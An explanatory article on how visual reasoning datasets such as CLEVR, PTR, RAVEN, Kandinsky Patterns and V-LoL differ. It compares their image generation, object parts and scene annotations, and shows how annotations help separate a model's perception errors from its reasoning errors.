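# How visual reasoning datasets differ, and how to compare them

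## What a visual reasoning dataset consists of

A visual reasoning dataset is a collection of images paired with questions or labels that require more than recognising a single object. Naming the animal in a photograph takes only recognition, but deciding whether a scene contains as many large things as metal spheres requires finding both groups, counting each and comparing the counts. Researchers use these datasets to train models and to measure how well models draw conclusions from images.

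People compare these datasets because a score means little without knowing what the items require. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026) reports that human accuracy averages 91% on PuzzleVQA and 51% on MM-IQ, both sets of visual puzzles. A model with 70% accuracy on both would score well below the human average on PuzzleVQA and well above it on MM-IQ.

### The pieces

A scene is an arrangement of objects, and each image depicts one scene. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that creates scenes and images in separate steps. The dataset contains 100,000 computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. For each image, a program randomly generates a scene of three to ten objects, giving each a shape, one of two sizes, one of two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber), one of eight colours and a position on the ground. Blender, a 3D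 graphics program, then renders the scene, with the lamps and camera shifted slightly each time.

The questions in CLEVR come from 90 handwritten families with slots for attributes, which a program fills to produce questions such as "How many red things are there?" Each question is also stored as a functional program, a chain of small operations that a computer can run. For this question, the functional program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones, and counts them. Running it on the scene's record gives the right answer without using the image.

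Every visual reasoning dataset needs a rule that determines the right answer, and in CLEVR that rule is the functional program. Johnson and colleagues found that everyday words such as "behind" change meaning with viewpoint and context, so they defined "behind" geometrically. One object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. Their generator also rejects questions with no single answer, such as one asking for the colour of "the cube to the right of the sphere" when several cubes are there.

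Other datasets are structured differently. Some have no questions and label every image according to a single rule. Others use many images in each problem. In ACRE, a set of CLEVR-style images about cause and effect by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), each problem has ten panels. Six show which objects light up a machine. For each of the other four, the model must answer that the machine would light up, that it would stay dark, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. An item is anything that is scored separately, so an ACRE problem contains four items. CURI, by Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2020), gives the model five images that fit a concept and twenty that do not, and the model must infer the concept before it classifies new images.

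The last part of a dataset is its split into training items, which a model learns from, and test items, which the builders hold back to score it. Many datasets add a validation set, which researchers use to adjust a model's settings without touching the test items. CLEVR has 70,000 images for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing, each with about ten questions. In the CLEVR paper, each finished model was run once on the test set. The wording of 17,335 test questions also appears in the training set, but the test images are new, so the answers may differ.

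How a dataset's builders choose test items matters as much as how many they hold back. CLEVR's test items come from the same random generator as its training items. People wrote each of the 2,000 questions in *WorldBench* (2026) so that at least one frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) got it wrong. A low score on WorldBench partly reflects this way of choosing questions.

### Synthetic images and photographs

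CLEVR's images are synthetic. The program that made them fixed every object's attributes before drawing anything, so each image has a complete and exact record of its scene. Johnson and colleagues point out that this record could replace the vision half of a system and give it "perfect sight". A researcher can then find out whether a model's wrong answers came from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning.

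A photograph comes with no such record, so people have to supply the facts. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) took 204,721 photographs from the MS COCO collection and had online workers write three questions about each. The workers were told to imagine a smart robot and stump it with a question that any person could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer earns min(*n*/3, 1) marks, where *n* is the number of workers who gave exactly that answer. If six workers wrote "white", two "tan" and two "off-white", a model gets one mark for "white" and two thirds of a mark for "tan".

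That answer key records agreement among people, which is usually a good guide to what a photograph shows and sometimes the only one available. One published example question is whether the person in the picture has 20/20 vision. The photograph doesn't show this, so the key records the workers' best guess. Questions like this also draw on knowledge from outside the image. CLEVR is designed to exclude such knowledge, so each image contains all the information its questions need.

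Some datasets fall between photographic and synthetic ones. GQA, which the survey *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019) covers, pairs each photograph with a graph of its objects, their attributes and their relations, similar to CLEVR's record of its scenes. VQA includes 50,000 clip-art scenes so that researchers can study reasoning without the difficulty of interpreting real photographs. Recent work often uses both kinds of image. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) runs experiments on a synthetic dataset derived from CLEVR and on several sets of photographs in which the model has to find a hidden rule.

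*BYO-Eval* (2025) directly tested whether results on synthetic images carry over to real ones. The researchers generated images of chessboards with one to eight pieces, rebuilt ten of the scenes for each number with real pieces, and had models count the pieces in both versions. Most models gave closely matching answers. This is decent evidence that results carry over for counting in tidy scenes, but the real boards were copies of the generated ones, so we can infer little from it about cluttered scenes such as a kitchen. Builders of synthetic datasets tend to acknowledge this limit. Johnson and colleagues warn that a system hand-built for CLEVR's small world might score well on CLEVR and fail everywhere else, and they recommend using CLEVR alongside other datasets.

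### Four reference datasets

CLEVR is the oldest of the four datasets and the one later builders copied most often. It has 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. One published example is "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" Suppose the scene holds a small rubber cylinder, a small metal cylinder, two large metal cubes and a rubber sphere. The answer is four, since the small metal cylinder belongs to both groups but counts once. CLEVR makes the objects easy to recognise because the difficulty is meant to lie in the chain of reasoning steps, so that a wrong answer would point to a missing skill.

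RAVEN, from 2019, takes its format from Raven's Progressive Matrices, the pattern puzzles used in intelligence tests. The solver sees a few panels of simple 2D shapes, works out how they change from one panel to the next, and chooses the image that belongs in the empty place. If the number of triangles grows by one at each step, for example, the correct image has one more triangle and also fits any other changes. Several rules usually operate at once, and the *Trends* survey reports an average of 6.29 per problem. It also lists 70,000 problems and 1,120,000 images, or sixteen images per problem, so RAVEN looks far bigger when measured in images than in problems. The problems contain no text. People who took the test got 84.4% right.

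PTR (Part Reasoning; Hong, Yi and colleagues, 2021) has about 70,000 synthetic scenes and some 700,000 generated questions. The scenes contain chairs, tables, beds, refrigerators and carts instead of plain solids, and each object is made of parts such as legs, doors and wheels. In one analogy question, the leg bars of a chair are perpendicular to the door of a refrigerator, and the model must give the colour of the part that has the same relation to the legs of a table. Other questions ask about stability, which the researchers determined by running each scene through a physics simulator to see which objects would stay in place. People scored 84.8%, almost the same as on RAVEN, though the two tests have little in common.

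Kandinsky Patterns are the most abstract of the four. Müller and Holzinger (2019) define a Kandinsky Figure as a square image of geometric objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position, none overlapping or cut off at the edge. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all figures for which a given statement is true. In their worked example, every figure has four objects, and the hidden statement is that these form two pairs, each pair sharing a shape, with one pair matching in colour and the other not. Two blue circles with a red and a yellow triangle belong to the pattern. Two blue circles with two red triangles do not, although they satisfy the simpler guess "two pairs of the same shape". The guess "two circles of one colour and two triangles of different colours" is too narrow because it excludes every valid figure that contains squares.

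Müller and Holzinger can therefore measure exactly how wrong a guess is. If *K*<sub>h</sub> is the set of figures that fit the guess and *K*<sub>gt</sub> the set that fits the true statement, the figures that refute the guess are those in only one of the two sets, (*K*<sub>h</sub> \ *K*<sub>gt</sub>) ∪ (*K*<sub>gt</sub> \ *K*<sub>h</sub>). They were more interested in whether a successful classifier's rule could be put into words that people understand than in sorting the figures correctly. Others have since used the same shapes for other purposes. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) has a version that resembles an IQ test, in which two figures share a pattern and the model picks a third to match.

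### V-LoL and its ten columns

In 1980 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski published a puzzle in which the solver must find a rule that separates five drawings of eastbound trains from five of westbound trains. It became a classic problem in inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of AI in which a program learns a logical rule from positive and negative examples plus background knowledge. The programs applied to it used written descriptions of the trains rather than the drawings. *V-LoL* (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) turned the trains into rendered 3D images. Its generator randomly chooses the colour, length, walls, roof, axles and load of each car, then labels the train eastbound if it obeys a rule that the user has written as a short logic program. It keeps generating trains until the two directions are equally common.

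One of the rules, called Theory X, makes a train eastbound if it has a short, closed car, or if a car carrying a barrel comes somewhere behind a car carrying a golden vase. For example, a train that has no short, closed car but carries a golden vase in its second car and a barrel in its last is eastbound, and swapping the two loads makes it westbound. The model receives only images and their labels, typically 1,000, and then has to classify 2,000 new images as eastbound or westbound.

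V-LoL is relevant here mainly for its comparison of ten datasets, including the four above, under ten headings. Hong and colleagues had earlier published a smaller comparison for PTR. In both, the dataset being introduced has a tick in every column, which is reason enough to check the datasets against the headings rather than accept the ticks.

| Column | The check it becomes |
|---|---|
| 3D | Do the images show three-dimensional scenes or flat shapes? |
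| Compositional objects | Do the objects consist of other objects or parts? |
| Rich scene information | Do depth maps, object outlines or similar records come with each image? |
| Variable number of test objects | Can test scenes hold more or fewer objects than training scenes? |
| Diagnostic | Can a researcher trace a wrong answer to a particular weakness? |
| Programmable logic | Can the user write the rule that labels the images? |
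| Relation | Does the answer depend on how objects stand to one another? |
| Arithmetic | Does it depend on comparing or calculating with quantities? |
| Analogy | Does it depend on carrying a relation over from one case to another? |
| ILP | Must the model learn a logical rule from examples and background knowledge? |

The "Diagnostic" check uses the word as CLEVR does, because the caption of Helff and colleagues' comparison does not define that column. Some cells of the comparison are also open to dispute. It has no column for the number of test items, and its "Variable number of test objects" column concerns how crowded a scene is. The counts have to come from elsewhere. There are 149,988 test questions in CLEVR, about 100,000 in PTR, 14,000 test problems in RAVEN if one applies its 6:2:2 split, and 2,000 test images in V-LoL's experiments.

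## How the images are made and whether objects have parts

Helff and colleagues' first column, "3D", depends on how a dataset's builders made the images. Some write a program that draws flat shapes, some write one that renders a three-dimensional scene, and others collect photographs. This choice affects how easily a model can misread an image before it does any reasoning. The second column, "Compositional objects", concerns whether the objects in the images have parts, as a table has a top and legs.

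### Flat drawings, rendered scenes and photographs

Flat drawings obscure objects the least. The objects in a Kandinsky Figure never overlap, and Müller and Holzinger also require each one to be easy for a person to recognise. A model may still confuse a small circle with a small square, but not because part of the shape is hidden.

Rendering, as Blender's *Introduction* to the subject defines it, is the process of turning a 3D scene into a 2D image. The scene exists first as a set of objects with positions in space, and the cameras, lights and materials determine what the image looks like. *CLEVR Image Generation*, the documentation for CLEVR's public code, describes the steps:

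1. Blender loads a base scene with a ground plane, a camera and several lamps.
2. The program shifts the camera and lamps by small random amounts.
3. It chooses the number of objects and places them one at a time at random positions. It rejects a position too close to an earlier object, or one that would leave two objects almost level from left to right or from front to back. If it runs out of attempts, it deletes every object and starts again.
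4. It renders a rough version without lighting or shading, with each object in its own flat colour, and counts the pixels of each colour. Every object must show at least 100 pixels.
5. Blender renders the final image, and the program saves the objects' true positions and attributes in a separate file.

The spacing rule and the pixel count replace manual inspection. Blender's manual advises artists to render a test image, fix whatever looks wrong and repeat until satisfied, which would be impractical for CLEVR's 100,000 images. Rendering one image takes about four seconds on a Pascal Titan X graphics card, so a single card could produce the whole dataset in under five days.

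Without the random shifts, the camera would show each spot on the ground at the same pixels in every image. A model could then learn to locate objects using a link between pixels and positions that wouldn't hold in any other set of images.

Rendering in 3D makes an image harder to read in several ways, including occlusion, where a nearer object hides part of a farther one. CLEVR requires at least 100 pixels of each object to be visible. That is only a 10 by 10 patch in a 320 by 240 image, so an object may be almost entirely hidden. Since each CLEVR object has a single colour, a small patch is enough to show the colour but may not distinguish a cube from a cylinder.

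Because of perspective, a large cube at the back of a scene can cover fewer pixels than a small one at the front, so a model has to take distance into account to judge which is larger. CLEVR defines "behind" by the camera's line of sight, so a view from the opposite side would reverse which object is behind the other. The *FORG3D Rendering Tool Documentation* describes a program that places two objects in a Blender scene and lets researchers render the same pair from different camera positions.

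Lighting changes the colours in the image. Cycles, one of Blender's rendering engines, follows rays that come straight from the camera, bounce off surfaces or pass through them, according to Blender's *Introduction* to the engine. A shiny red sphere therefore has white highlights and reflections of nearby objects, and a model must still recognise it as one red object.

Dataset builders decide how hard their images are to interpret. V-LoL's images can always be translated into an exact description, which Helff and colleagues list as a limitation because poor light and occlusion can make objects hard to identify in real settings. A tick under "3D" therefore means that the images show depth, but not that they are as hard to interpret as photographs.

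Photographs show far more kinds of object than rendered scenes, and they have occlusion, perspective and uneven light without anyone arranging them. Rendered scenes are easier to control, because a researcher can change one object and render the scene again with everything else the same. To do that with a photograph, a researcher would have to rebuild the scene by hand, as BYO-Eval did with its chessboards.

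### Furniture with labelled parts

A CLEVR cube has one colour and one material. In PTR, a chair can have cyan legs, a green seat and a grey back, so a question about "the colour of the chair" has no single answer. PTR's objects come from PartNet, a collection of 26,671 3D models in which people have labelled more than half a million parts. Hong and colleagues used over 10,000 of these models for PTR's five categories, which they chose partly because the categories share parts. For example, chairs, tables and beds can all have legs, and some tables have doors, as refrigerators do.

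To build a scene, the program puts down a floor and three walls with random textures, shifts the camera and lamps as in CLEVR, and adds three to six objects. Each kind of part on an object gets one of eight colours. Hong and colleagues turn the objects so that they are easy to recognise, because recognition is not meant to be the hard part. They also use different 3D models in the training and test scenes, so a chair in a test scene is new to the system but built from familiar kinds of parts. In CLEVR, every cube in the test images has the same geometry as the cubes in the training images.

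PTR's questions pick out objects by their parts. To answer "What is the color of the sleep area of the bed with brown legs?", a program can take all the beds, list their parts, keep the beds that have brown legs, list the parts of the remaining bed, find the sleep area and return its colour. PTR's programs have three operations for moving between objects and their parts, which CLEVR's programs lack. One lists the parts of a set of objects, one keeps the objects that have a certain part, and one keeps the objects that have a certain number of such parts.

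This makes even simple questions harder. In tests by Hong and colleagues, people answered 95.4% of object-counting questions correctly, but only 82.9% of part-counting questions. NS-VQA, a neuro-symbolic model (a neural network that reads the image, joined to a program that reasons over symbols), fell from 80.8% to 60.6%. MDETR, a purely neural model, fell from 67.9% to 51.2%. Always giving the most common training answer would score about 20% on either kind of question, so the drop isn't because part counts are harder to guess. These models date from 2021 or earlier and tell us little about current ones, but the human scores suggest that counting parts is harder in itself. Occlusion is probably one reason. A chair can hide its own back legs, and some of PTR's questions specify "visible legs".

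### How PTR decides what is straight and what will fall

Some of PTR's questions depend on whether two parts are parallel or perpendicular, which makes sense only for parts that are roughly straight or flat. Hong and colleagues therefore test whether the 3D model of each part is close to a line or a plane. For a line, their program picks two random points on the part and calculates the line through them. It does this 1,000 times and averages the equations. It then picks 2,500 more points and checks whether most of them fit the average line. The test for a plane is the same, except that the program picks three points each time instead of two.

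On a straight table leg, a line through two surface points that are far apart runs nearly along the leg. Averaging such lines tends to cancel the small errors caused by the leg's thickness, and most of the 2,500 points lie close to the result. A line through two points close together might run across the leg instead, so the program requires a minimum distance that depends on the size of the part. On a strongly curved chair back, each set of three points gives a plane with a different tilt, and the average plane misses much of the back. Some gently curved parts may still count as straight or flat, because only a majority of the points has to lie close to the average line or plane.

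When parts are represented as lines and planes, their relations follow from geometry. Let **d** be a unit vector along a line and **n** a unit vector perpendicular to a plane. The line is perpendicular to the plane if |**d** · **n**| = 1 and parallel to it if **d** · **n** = 0. For example, a horizontal bar between a chair's legs is perpendicular to a refrigerator door if the bar runs in the direction the door faces, even when the two objects are on opposite sides of the room.

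These relations hold in the 3D scene but not necessarily in the image, where perspective makes parallel legs appear to converge. People answered 76.4% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 85.7% of the questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of or behind another. Some of the program-generated geometric answers are probably hard to see from a single viewpoint.

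Stability also depends on more than the image shows. In some PTR scenes, objects tilt, lean against a wall or rest on top of one another. Hong and colleagues use the Bullet physics simulator to measure how far each object shifts and turns over time. An object counts as stable if the change stays within a threshold.

They move each unstable object left, right, forwards and backwards, at four distances in each direction, and check whether any of the sixteen new positions would keep it standing. The results answer questions such as which way a toppling chair should move to become stable. People got 74.0% of the stability questions right, well above the 43.5% from always giving the most common answer, but low enough to suggest that people and the simulator sometimes disagree about what will fall.

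Existing rendering code can be adapted to make scenes from objects with parts. *Super CLEVR*, a dataset with 20,000 training images, uses a modified version of CLEVR's code with 3D models from a collection called CGPart. Its documentation lists the parts of each object.

### One train in two styles

The largest object in V-LoL is the train, with the same locomotive pulling a number of cars in every image. V-LoL can show the same train as a detailed model train or as a row of plain blocks like those in CLEVR. Every feature of a model-train car has a counterpart in the block version.

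| Feature of a car | Model train | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yellow, green, grey, red or blue | The same five |
| Length | Short or long | Short or long |
| Wall | Solid or railing | Black top or not |
| Roof | None, frame, flat, barred or peaked | Cube, cylinder, hemisphere, cone with its tip cut off, or hexagonal prism |
| Axles | Two or three | Black bottom or not |
| Number of loads | None to three | None to three |
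| Kind of load | Blue box, golden vase, barrel, diamond, metal pot or oval vase | Sphere, pyramid, cube, cylinder, cone or torus |

Combining features in this way produces many possible images. A CLEVR object can have 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour, and Helff and colleagues count 48 possible forms for an ACRE object. For a V-LoL car they give both 22,000 and 2,200, but only 2,200 agrees with their total of 23.4 trillion possible trains of two to four cars, since 2,200<sup>4</sup> is about 23.4 trillion. Having many combinations does not make a dataset hard, because a model that can recognise each feature separately does not need to have seen every combination.

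Helff and colleagues trained several kinds of model on each style to test whether the detailed one is harder. They used Theory X, the rule about short, closed cars and barrels behind golden vases. Each model scored about the same on both styles. On model trains against a plain background, three neural image classifiers scored between 84% and 90% after training on 1,000 images. Changing the background between training and testing lowered the neural models' scores far more than changing the style did.

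This is good evidence that the extra detail of the model trains lowers scores only slightly under Theory X, but another of Helff and colleagues' rules requires counting axles, which Theory X does not. Under that rule, a train is eastbound if the position of at least one car equals both its number of loads and its number of axles, such as a second car with two loads and two axles. A viewer can count the axles in the model-train style, but the block style has none, so a model has to learn which number a black bottom stands for. The two styles might therefore give different scores under this rule. The comparison also doesn't show whether flat drawings or photographs would be easier, since Blender rendered both styles.

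The block style also shows that whether an object has parts can depend on how it is drawn. The model-train cars have separate axles that can be counted, while the block version uses colour to show the number of axles.

### Having parts is a matter of degree

Other datasets fall between CLEVR, whose solids clearly have no parts, and PTR, whose furniture clearly does. *BONGARD-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 generated puzzles modelled on a hundred that the Russian computer scientist M. M. Bongard designed in the 1960s. Each puzzle has six images that fit a concept and six that do not, and the solver must decide whether new images fit.

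The drawings come from short programs in LOGO, a programming language in which commands move a "turtle" that leaves a line behind it. The two basic commands draw a straight line and an arc. Each takes a length, an angle and a style, which can be plain, zigzag, or a row of small triangles, circles or squares. For example, line(triangle, 1.000, 0.664) draws a line of the maximum length out of small triangles, with the angle given on a scale from 0 to 1. A line can therefore consist of shapes, and several lines can make up a larger shape.

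Whether those small triangles matter depends on the type of puzzle. In the "free-form" puzzles, the concept is an exact sequence of two to nine strokes, and an image may not fit only because one straight line is drawn as a zigzag. In the "basic shape" puzzles, the concept is one of 627 named shapes or a pair of them, such as a fan and a trapezoid. A trapezoid drawn with rows of circles still counts as a trapezoid, so a solver who pays attention to the circles will go wrong. A pair of shapes is also a weaker kind of composition than a chair, since neither shape is part of the other.

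Even the number of parts can depend on the puzzle. Nie and colleagues show a figure with crossing lines that fits the concept "four straight lines" in one puzzle, where a line continues through a crossing, and "six straight lines" in another, where each crossing splits the lines it touches. Any single part count assigned to the figure in advance would be wrong for one of the puzzles.

Neural networks can easily recognise the shapes in these flat drawings, but the puzzles built from them are still hard. Nie and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise convex shapes and another to recognise figures with two parts, and both reached about 97% accuracy on new images. On the puzzles, the highest score among the eight models in their main comparison was between 64% and 73% on each of four test sets, where guessing would score 50%. Some of that gap comes from the number of examples, since each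 classifier learned from 28,000 images and each puzzle provides twelve.

Kandinsky Patterns vary more than any other dataset here, because anyone can write a new pattern. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) uses six patterns, including two pairs of objects with the same shape, a pair of objects close together, and nine circles, three each of red, blue and yellow. All six are about whole objects, and no object contains another.

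*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a version with an extra level. Each scene has three sub-figures with three objects in each. The colours in a sub-figure follow one of three patterns: all the same, all different, or two alike and one different. The shapes also follow one of these patterns. A scene is valid if all three sub-figures have the same colour pattern or all three have the same shape pattern. For example, a scene with three red objects in the first sub-figure, three blue in the second and three yellow in the third is valid whatever the shapes are. If one of the yellow objects turns red, the scene is valid only if the shape patterns match. A pattern is a property of the group that no single object could have, which is a modest form of composition.

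In "Objects and Shapes", one of Müller and Holzinger's own challenges, small shapes are arranged to form big ones. A big square may contain only blue and red small shapes, a big triangle only yellow and red, and a big circle only yellow and blue. A big shape also may not contain any small shape of its own kind. A big square built from blue circles and red triangles is therefore correct, but replacing one of the circles with a small blue square or a yellow circle makes it incorrect.

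In "Objects and Shapes", a solver must see both the small shapes and the big shape they form. PTR also requires attention to both levels, but its scene records list the big object, with its parts under it. By Müller and Holzinger's definition, a Kandinsky Figure contains only the small objects, and the big shape exists only in their arrangement. Müller and Holzinger's other two challenges use only circles. Helff and colleagues mark Kandinsky Patterns as having no "Compositional objects", which is right for those two challenges and for the six patterns in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, but hard to defend for "Objects and Shapes".

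## Which scene annotations are supplied and what they allow

A scene annotation is ground-truth information that comes with an image, such as the position of each object or the pixels it covers. Researchers use annotations to train models, generate questions, and find out why a model got an answer wrong. The third column in Helff and colleagues' comparison, "Rich scene information", has a cross for CLEVR. CLEVR does come with annotations, but the cross is accurate in that Johnson and colleagues list neither depth maps nor object outlines among them.

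### What the annotations record

Scene annotations can include each object's attributes, such as its colour and material, and its 3D position. A scene graph combines such facts, with each object as a node that has its attributes and each relation, such as "to the left of", as a link between two nodes. PTR's scene graphs also have nodes for object parts.

Other annotations connect objects to pixels. A bounding box is a rectangle drawn around an object, and a mask marks exactly the pixels that show it. If a chair hides part of a table, their boxes overlap, and only the masks show which pixels in the overlap belong to the chair. Researchers use boxes and masks to train networks that find objects. They have also used masks to correct models that rely on the wrong objects, for example on CLEVR-Hans, a CLEVR-style dataset with misleading cues.

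A depth map gives the distance from the camera at each pixel, which helps distinguish a large cube far away from a small one nearby. PTR also supplies the camera's position and orientation, which help a researcher work out where a point in the scene appears in the image. Hong and colleagues included the depth and camera data for future models that work in 3D.

Programs record how a question or drawing was generated. CLEVR's question programs let researchers group questions by the operations they need. Johnson and colleagues define a question's type by the last operation in its program, so "How many red things are there?" is a counting question. CLEVR's generator also uses the scene record to write questions, so when a scene contains no spheres, it skips every question about what lies to the right of a sphere.

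Each of BONGARD-LOGO's drawing programs produces one shape, but Nie and colleagues point out that several programs can produce the same shape. For example, a turtle can draw a triangle with unequal sides starting from any corner, and each starting point puts the commands in a different order. A model's program may therefore be right even if it differs from the recorded one.

### What each dataset supplies

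| Dataset | Facts about the scene | Facts about the pixels | Programs and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTR | Attributes, locations and orientations of objects and parts; their relations; line and plane equations; stability | Object and part masks; depth; camera position and orientation | A program for each question |
| V-LoL | Attributes of each car; 3D positions | Masks; bounding boxes; depth | The rule that labels the trains |
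| ACRE | Shape, material and colour of each object | Masks; bounding boxes | None listed |
| CLEVR | Shape, size, colour, material and position on the ground; spatial relations | None listed | A program for each question |
| BONGARD-LOGO | None listed | None listed | A drawing program for each shape |

It is harder to say which annotations Kandinsky Patterns and RAVEN supply. In Kandinsky Patterns, the objects in each figure and the true statement behind each pattern are known by definition, and Müller and Holzinger publish both the image sets for their challenges and the program that generates figures. Helff and colleagues' comparison table marks RAVEN as lacking "Rich scene information". But Zhang and colleagues mention a method for similar puzzles that uses annotations of their structure, which would not count under that heading.

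Users can sometimes produce annotations that a dataset lacks. CLEVR's public code draws a flat-colour picture of each scene to check which objects are visible, and a user who saved that picture would have a mask for each object. PTR and V-LoL, which also render scenes in Blender, include depth maps, and a user could probably adapt CLEVR's code to save depth maps too. The Kandinsky generator must have a list of the objects in a figure before it can draw them, so a user could save that list.

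However, rerunning a generator makes new random scenes. To get annotations for the published images this way, the user would have to recreate every random choice, including the small shifts of the camera and lamps. Regenerated scenes are useful for training and diagnosis, but scores on them are not directly comparable with published scores on the original test set.

The record is also less reliable when an AI image generator replaces the renderer, and the images then need to be checked against it. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which a model is shown one image that fits a hidden concept and a few that do not. Its images came from a generator prompted for animals with a particular shape, texture and pattern. When people checked the 1,600 results, only 1,103 had all three requested attributes.

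### How much annotations raised scores

PTR's 2021 scores allow a comparison of models trained on different annotations. MAC is a neural network that answers a question by attending to the image in repeated steps, and MAC(P) is the same network with information about parts added to its input.

| Model | What it learned from, besides images and questions | Accuracy on PTR |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | Answers | 57.5% |
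| MAC(P) | Answers, masks, attributes | 58.9% |
| MDETR | Answers, locations of parts, links between words and parts | 59.8% |
| NS-VQA | Masks, attributes, question programs | 62.1% |
| People | | 84.8% |

NS-VQA did not train on answers, and it needed only some of the available annotations. Its image-reading network learned to find objects and parts from masks for 20% of the training data. The network that translates questions into programs learned from 1,000 examples, a small number compared with PTR's roughly 520,000 training questions.

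Hong and colleagues' table doesn't fully support their conclusion that extra supervision is crucial for this kind of reasoning. MAC and MAC(P) are the only pair that differ just in the information about parts, and adding it raised the score by 1.4 points. MDETR and NS-VQA are different kinds of model, so their higher scores could come from their design, their annotations or both.

All of these gains are small compared with the 22.7-point gap between NS-VQA and people. The human score comes from graduate students who first studied PTR's concepts and some sample questions with answers. Three of them answered each of 2,500 test questions, and Hong and colleagues took the majority answer. One person working alone would probably score somewhat lower, but hardly enough to close the gap.

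Two other datasets allow cleaner comparisons. For BONGARD-LOGO, Nie and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the first stage of training. One learned general image features without labels, and the other learned to predict the drawing program of each shape. Learning from programs raised accuracy by between 2.3 and 6.8 points on the four test sets. For CURI, Vedantam and colleagues found that teaching models to state the true concept behind each set of examples raised mean average precision by 2.8 points on average. This measure is high when a model ranks the scenes that fit a concept above those that do not. Training annotations therefore added a few points in all three datasets, at least for models of 2020 and 2021.

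### Separating errors of seeing from errors of reasoning

Scene annotations are more valuable for diagnosing errors. Suppose a CLEVR scene has four metal objects and a model counts three. It may have mistaken a metal cube for a rubber one, or it may have recognised all four and miscounted. The researcher can't tell which from the answer alone. If the model answers four when given a correct list of the objects and their materials, it probably misread the image.

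The same idea works for a whole test. If *A*<sub>image</sub> is a model's accuracy from images and *A*<sub>true</sub> its accuracy from true annotations, the shortfall from a perfect score has two parts:

100 − *A*<sub>image</sub> = (*A*<sub>true</sub> − *A*<sub>image</sub>) + (100 − *A*<sub>true</sub>)

The first part estimates what the model loses by misreading images, and the second what it loses by reasoning badly about correct facts.

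Hong and colleagues ran this test on NS-VQA, a suitable model because its image-reading network is separate from the program that works out the answer. They first replaced the network's masks with the true ones, then its attributes too. With both replaced, NS-VQA answered PTR's concept and arithmetic questions perfectly, so its errors on those questions had come from misreading the images. With only the true masks it did much worse, so the network had misjudged what the parts were or what colour they had, as well as where they were.

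NS-VQA still did poorly on geometry and physics. The remaining errors were probably also errors in perception, though judging from an image whether a chair will topple is much harder than naming its colour. PTR's programs answer a question about stability by looking up a label, and one about geometry by looking up which parts have the required relation, so the right program with complete annotations would always give the right answer. NS-VQA's network estimates stability and the equations of lines and planes from the image, and the attributes that Hong and colleagues replaced probably did not include these estimates.

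Annotations also let a researcher keep the image-reading step fixed and change the reasoning method. Zhang and colleagues used ACRE's masks and attributes to train one image-reading network, then passed its output to three different methods for working out what lights up the machine. The methods got 46.6%, 59.3% and 66.3% of the questions right, and these differences come from the reasoning because all three used the same readings. The best method got 91.6% right when the object had been tested by itself, but 12.0% when the object had appeared only alongside others while the machine was lit, which left its effect undetermined. Misread images could not plausibly explain such a large drop.

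V-LoL shows that correct scene descriptions do not guarantee correct classification. Helff and colleagues gave two ILP programs, Aleph and Popper, true descriptions of the trains and had them learn Theory X. They then took westbound trains with a barrel in front of a golden vase and swapped the two loads, which makes the trains eastbound. Popper classified 95.7% of these trains correctly before the swap and 3.6% after it, while Aleph classified 98.2% correctly after it. Because Popper's descriptions were true, the rule it learned must have been wrong, probably because it ignored the order of the loads. When both programs used descriptions that a network had produced from the images, Popper classified 11.0% correctly after the swap and Aleph 98.0%.

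### The same test on newer models

Most recent models have no separate image-reading part to replace, but researchers can write correct facts about the scene into the prompt. *GraFT* (Du, Ropero and colleagues, 2026) does this for VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of real rooms. It uses human annotations to build a scene graph with each object's label, position, size and orientation. The table shows average scores out of 100 on five kinds of question about counts, sizes and distances.

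| Input | OpenAI's o3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.2 | 36.8 |
| True scene graph as text | 89.3 | 55.4 |
| True scene graph, with tools that do the calculation | 95.2 | 92.3 |

By the formula, o3 lost 36.1 points to misreading and 10.7 to reasoning, while Qwen lost 18.6 to misreading and 44.6 to reasoning. Most of Qwen's reasoning trouble was in calculating with long lists of coordinates, since it came within three points of o3 when simple programs did the geometry (third row).

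Ogata and colleagues found weaknesses in both reasoning and perception among current models. Their test problems require a process of elimination. For example, if the one image that fits the concept shows a cat-like animal with a certain texture and pattern, and the other images share its texture or pattern but not its shape, then the shape must define the concept. Many models failed to work this out even when given the true attributes, especially when they had to combine evidence from several images. Others did well with the true attributes but much worse with the attributes they had identified themselves, so their main weakness was perception.

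Photographs rarely allow this test. Ogata and colleagues also built a set of photographs of newly described species, for which nobody has listed the attributes that define each concept. Guiding the models' reasoning helped little when the other images showed very closely related species, so they concluded that perception was the limit in those cases. This evidence is reasonable but less direct, because the guidance itself may have been poor.

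When there are no annotations, some researchers use another model to diagnose errors. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the question, an answer to check and the correct answer, and instructs it to decide whether the answer contains a perception error of one of five types: misidentified objects, wrong attributes, wrong spatial relations, miscounts or misread text. This works for any dataset with an answer key, but the prompt contains no record of the scene, so the judge can make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Comparing answers with true annotations avoids this problem.

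### Facts that a model sees but does not use

Replacing an image with a written list of facts is an imperfect way to separate seeing from reasoning. It corrects the model's mistakes in reading the image, but it also changes the form of the input, and a model may handle text better or worse than images. In Du and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's score on relative-distance questions fell from 40.0 with the video to 20.0 with the true scene graph as text. The formula would give a negative loss from misreading here, which makes no sense as a diagnosis.

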